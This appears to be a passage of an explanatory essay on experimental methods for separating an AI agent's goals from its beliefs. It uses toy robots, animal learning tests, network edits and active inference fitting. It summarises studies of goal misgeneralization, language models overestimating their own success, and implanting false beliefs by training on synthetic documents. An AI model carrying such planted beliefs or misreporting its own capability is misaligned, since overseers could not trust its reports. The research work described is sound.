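In the smallest Qwen model tested, a direction fitted to announced runs separated good from bad outcomes with a score of 0.83 in announced runs but only 0.58 in unannounced ones, where 0.5 is chance. A direction that simply represented how good the outcome was should have worked equally well in both once the model knew its own result. Swapping the announcement in the transcript reversed the average reading, while swapping the report of where the model had landed had little effect. Someone who treated this direction as a forecast or a preference would partly be measuring the effect of the announcement.

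### The belief that ignores evidence

Suppose the hopeful robot's 0.9 counts as much as ten past trips, nine of them early. After 100 more trips, 60 of them early, its estimate falls to 69/110, or 63%. The short cut is then worth 1.25 to it, so it switches to the main road. The keen robot already had the right odds and doesn't switch.

Now suppose the robot holds the 0.9 as firmly as if it rested on 10,000 trips. The same 100 trips lower it only to 0.897, and the short cut is still worth 1.79. This robot is nearly the same as the stubborn one, and it behaves just as the keen one does. An experimenter who relied on this test would conclude that the robot preferred being early strongly enough to justify the risk, when it had a false belief that was clamped in place.

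The other tests reveal the clamped belief because they depend on how the robot uses the 90% figure. A robot with this belief still forecasts 90% for another vehicle, turns down insurance, and keeps taking the short cut when its success rate drops.

A network may also be unable to learn during the test. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end. When they made the end wall permeable, the agents kept going through it all 114 times they reached it. Carrying on after finding no coin at the end could reflect a preference for moving right. It could equally reflect a false belief about where the coin was, because the agents had no way to correct one. They were feedforward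 networks, which have no memory of earlier moments, and their training had ended.

Language models can learn from what is in their context. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of solving. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

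Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little but learned to accept far fewer contracts, about half of them, which was the ideal share. The researchers attribute this to risk aversion. Because a model's choices can change much more than its stated beliefs, an experimenter running this test should record both.

How firmly a language model holds a belief also depends on how the model acquired it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared false facts given in a prompt with ones learned by training on 10,000 synthetic documents. The trained-in beliefs were more resistant to argument over several turns. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model came to believe false facts from such documents even though it rated many of the documents as likely to be machine-written. Nothing suggests that these models wanted the facts to be true, so resistance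 to argument is weak evidence of a preference.

### Offering insurance

Suppose the robot can pay 0.2 for insurance that pays 1 if the parcel is late. The keen robot expects a payout of 0.4 and buys it, while the hopeful and stubborn robots expect 0.1 and decline. A robot should buy at this price if it thinks the parcel has more than a 20% chance of being late. Varying the price would show more precisely what each robot believes.

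The test assumes the robot cares only about its average payout. Suppose the hopeful robot has 1.1 units of money, would lose 1 if the parcel were late, and values money by its logarithm. It expects an average log value of −0.14 without cover and −0.11 with it, so it buys cover despite its optimism. The test can also mistake the keen robot for the hopeful one. If money were worth only a sixth as much to the keen robot after a late delivery, it would refuse cover at any price above 0.1, as the hopeful robot does.

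Offering insurance on another vehicle's trip should help with the second problem, because the robot's own delivery would no longer affect the payout's value. The experimenter could first offer bets with known odds to deal with risk aversion.

Barkan and colleagues ran a similar test with contracts instead of insurance. They found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but that those estimates were too high. This suggests that the models accepted bad contracts because of the high estimates, not because of a preference for doing the work. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same decisions. They also had to switch off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chances.

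Newer models still overestimate themselves. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two benchmarks, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. An overconfident model may have little information about its own abilities, rather than a bias toward the outcome it is rewarded for. One way to check would be to raise the reward for success, keep the task the same, and see whether its estimate of success rises.

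### Changing the worth, then the link

Psychologists use two procedures to find out why an animal keeps performing an action. One is outcome devaluation, used since the 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, often by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride that makes the rat ill. As *Place vs. Response Learning* explains, researchers call the pressing goal-directed if the rat now stops and habitual if it carries on. They usually deliver no food during the test, so that the rat can't learn from new rewards. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had been working for than after drinking their fill of a different one.

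The other procedure, contingency degradation, leaves the food just as attractive but breaks its link with the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical version, in which food arrives whether or not the animal presses. The animal then presses less, which suggests it had learned what the lever does and kept this knowledge up to date.

These procedures change how much an outcome is worth and what the agent believes leads to it, which are the two things we want to separate. For the robots, devaluation means making an early arrival worth no more than an on-time one. All three then take the main road, so their choices don't distinguish them, although a robot that took the short cut from habit would keep taking it. The forecast is more informative because devaluation shouldn't change it. If it falls when the early arrival loses its extra worth, the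 robot's preference was inflating it.

Changing the link does reveal the stubborn robot. If the market gets crowded and the short cut works only 30% of the time, the keen and hopeful robots eventually stop taking the short cut, but the stubborn one doesn't. A robot that responds to changes in worth but never to changes in the link probably has a clamped belief.

An agent without a clamped belief can show the same pattern for a while. Some agents store predictions of where their actions usually lead but have no model for working out new ones. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that such agents adapt quickly when rewards change, but not when their stored predictions become outdated. The experimenter therefore has to give the agent time to relearn before concluding that its belief is fixed.

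Heavy training can also hide both effects. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* reports that overtrained rats and humans seem insensitive to both procedures. But the evidence for humans is mixed. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report a similar failure with a version of that test in which responding prevents the reward.

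Subjects may also fail the devaluation test because they lack knowledge. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes that had become worthless. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Someone who saw only their responses might conclude that they still wanted the outcomes.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a version of the devaluation test for machines. The experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then make one outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. A separate test would check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, the experimenter would silence the pathway that links cues directly to responses,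 if the network has an identifiable one. If the agent then stopped responding for the worthless outcome, that response had been habitual.

Schulz and Scheuber haven't run this experiment, and there seems to be no published devaluation study of this kind on a language model. Language models are trained on text about habits, so they could imitate the expected result. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving a written description of the training to a copy of the model that hasn't been through it, and seeing whether the copy behaves the same way.

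*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports the closest experiment on the link. A small language model had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. One copy then usually earned a reward for that answer, while a second copy received the same rewards whatever it answered. Choosing B first carried a small penalty for both. Over eight pairs, the copies whose rewards depended on their answers gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, and the other copies gave it in 634.

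This resembles contingency degradation, but it provides little evidence about beliefs. The rewards adjusted the network's weights directly, so the twins could have abandoned the answer without representing what it led to. Schulz mainly wanted to know whether the copies with control would learn a new task faster, and they did.

### Editing the network

If an experimenter can find the number that makes the short cut attractive, changing it should show whether it encodes a goal or a belief. Lowering the keen robot's 3 to 2 sends it to the main road but leaves its forecast for the short cut at 60%. Lowering the hopeful robot's 0.9 to 0.6 also sends it to the main road, but changes its forecast too. As before, the forecast has to be for a fixed plan.

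Finding the right number to change is difficult because an experimenter might instead find the 1.8, which combines the chance of success with the worth of succeeding. Lowering the 1.8 would change the route but not the forecast, so it would look like a preference even in the hopeful robot. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies "value neurons" in language models, and other neurons that respond when a solution goes better or worse than the model predicted. If a correct answer always earns the same reward, expected reward and the chance of success change together, so a value neuron could be tracking either. Changing the reward for a correct answer would help to separate them.

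An edit can also change a network's behaviour without showing how the network normally produces it. When Li and colleagues pushed the Qwen model's activity along their good-versus-bad direction, 3.8% of its actions changed, compared with at most 1% for pushes of the same size in random directions. Announcing a bad outcome changed about 41% of its actions. Removing the direction hardly reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad announcements, so its response to them mostly didn't depend on that direction.

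After reinforcement learning in mazes, the same kind of model relied on the direction more. Removing it at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with 2% before training. The direction also became much better at predicting the remaining reward. This is decent evidence that training produced something related to value. But the experiments measured how the edits changed actions, not forecasts, so they don't show whether the direction represents a preference, a belief or a mixture.

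Some networks have a part labelled "value" that no longer affects their choices. Langosco and colleagues' agents had one network that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall, yet the agent walked straight through. Editing the critic after training would not have changed the agent's actions, because the critic influenced them only during training.

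*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a different kind of edit, in which the experimenter would push a model's activity in a positive direction when it reached gold and in a negative one when it reached mould, without any verbal feedback. If the direction registers reward, the model should learn to seek gold, then switch to mould after the experimenter reverses the pushes. This would test whether the direction works as a reward signal, but not whether the model's forecasts are accurate.

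### Keeping the goal and replacing the world model

If an agent has a separate world model, the experimenter can replace it with an accurate one and leave everything else unchanged. The keen robot still takes the short cut, because 0.6 · 3 is still 1.8. The hopeful and stubborn robots no longer have the mistaken 0.9, so they take the main road. Moving the robots to a new city would be a stronger test, since a robot that wants to be early should find fast routes there too.

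Nuijten and de Vries's agent would suit this test, because its goal isn't part of its world model. The replacement model must describe observations in the same way as the old one, or the agent's preferences about them will refer to nothing. If an agent stores its goal in codes that only its old model uses, it may fail after the swap even though it had a real goal.

The test can also misclassify optimism as a goal if the optimism comes from the planner. A planner that assumes success would distort the new model's probabilities just as it did the old one's, so the preference for the short cut could remain after the swap.

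None of the experiments above replaced a world model in this way. This would be hard in many networks, because the knowledge and the goal are spread through the same weights, leaving no separate world model to remove.

### Reading a forecast from choices

Several of these tests need a forecast, and a network that only outputs actions doesn't provide one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's choices contain a forecast, provided the agent can pursue many different goals on request. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that depend on the same chance event.

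For example, the experimenter could plan ten trips by the short cut and give the robot two ways to succeed. It can turn left first, and succeed if at most k of the trips are early. Or it can turn right first, and succeed if more than k are early. A robot that believes the short cut works 60% of the time turns right when k is 5 and left when k is 6. One that believes 90% keeps turning right until k reaches 9. The choices reveal the belief because the robot gains nothing from early arrivals as such. (The experimenter should also swap left and right, in case it likes one of them.)

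The theorem limits how far the recovered probabilities can be from the true ones, but only for an agent that is good at achieving its goals, which a very optimistic agent isn't. With k at 8, the hopeful robot picks a goal with a 5% chance of success over one with a 95% chance. Its switching point is still evidence of what it believes, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the method works.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) relaxes the requirement by testing one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent then needs to be capable only on those goals. The method would suit a network that is accurate about most things but possibly biased about one.

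Another option is to train a probe, a small classifier that detects information in a network's activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes for goal-related information with changes to the agent's surroundings. It also warns that an agent may fail such tests for lack of ability rather than lack of a goal. Probes can also detect information that the network never uses.

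### Fitting an active inference model

In April 2026, Wilson and colleagues proposed using active inference to measure agency in AI systems. They borrow computational phenotyping from psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces someone's behaviour and look at which of its parameters explain that behaviour. Their models store beliefs and preferences separately, so in principle a good fit could show which of the two an AI system has.

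For their demonstration, they set the agent's beliefs themselves instead of attempting such a fit. They built a small maze by hand, with cheese on one side, a shock on the other and a cue that reveals which is which. They calculated the agent's "empowerment", which is the most information its choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment at the start, because going left and going right look equally uncertain. It has 0 bits once it is stuck on either side, and 1.585 bits after it sees the cue, when its three actions lead to three different observations.

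Empowerment measures how much control the agent believes it has. In this maze, an agent that wanted the shock would get the same three scores as one that wanted the cheese. An agent that wrongly believed it could control its surroundings would score higher than one that knew it couldn't. The metric therefore doesn't identify goals or detect optimism. Wilson and colleagues suggest that high-agency systems need governance that acts on their preferences, but this would first require finding out what those preferences are.

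Parameter recovery tests whether a fit could do that. Researchers simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to its behaviour, and check whether they get the same parameters back. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) did this with simulated agents choosing between two uncertain options. It fitted parameters related to value but treated the agent's beliefs about how the task works as known. Applied to the hopeful robot, this approach would fix the chance of success at 0.6 and estimate the value of an early arrival as 3.

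*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It fits preferences to language models' choices in games and allows for mistakes and a tendency to repeat moves, but it calculates each action's value from assumed game dynamics. A model that misunderstood the game could therefore appear to have unusual preferences.

Fitting both sides at once is harder. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found that an agent's prior uncertainty and the noise in its senses were hard to recover together, because behaviour depends mostly on their relative weight. Fixing one at its true value made the other much easier to recover. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026), a simulated agent's perceptual bias could be recovered when the agent's choices were consistent but not when they were very noisy.

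Even versions of active inference can be hard to tell apart. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) found that its fullest active inference model was often mistaken for simpler versions. A network may also not fit the theory at all. In the journal version of the value-profiles study, *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, none of the active inference models fitted the behaviour of two simple reinforcement learners well.

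These studies don't show that preferences and beliefs can be recovered together from an unfamiliar network's ordinary behaviour. Adding the insurance test would help with the robots, whose usual routes are identical. Suppose a robot buys cover only when the average payout it expects exceeds the price. If it stops buying when the price passes 0.4, it believes the chance of success is 0.6, and its choice of routes then shows that it values an early arrival at 3. If it stops at 0.1, it believes the chance is 0.9 and values an early arrival at 2.
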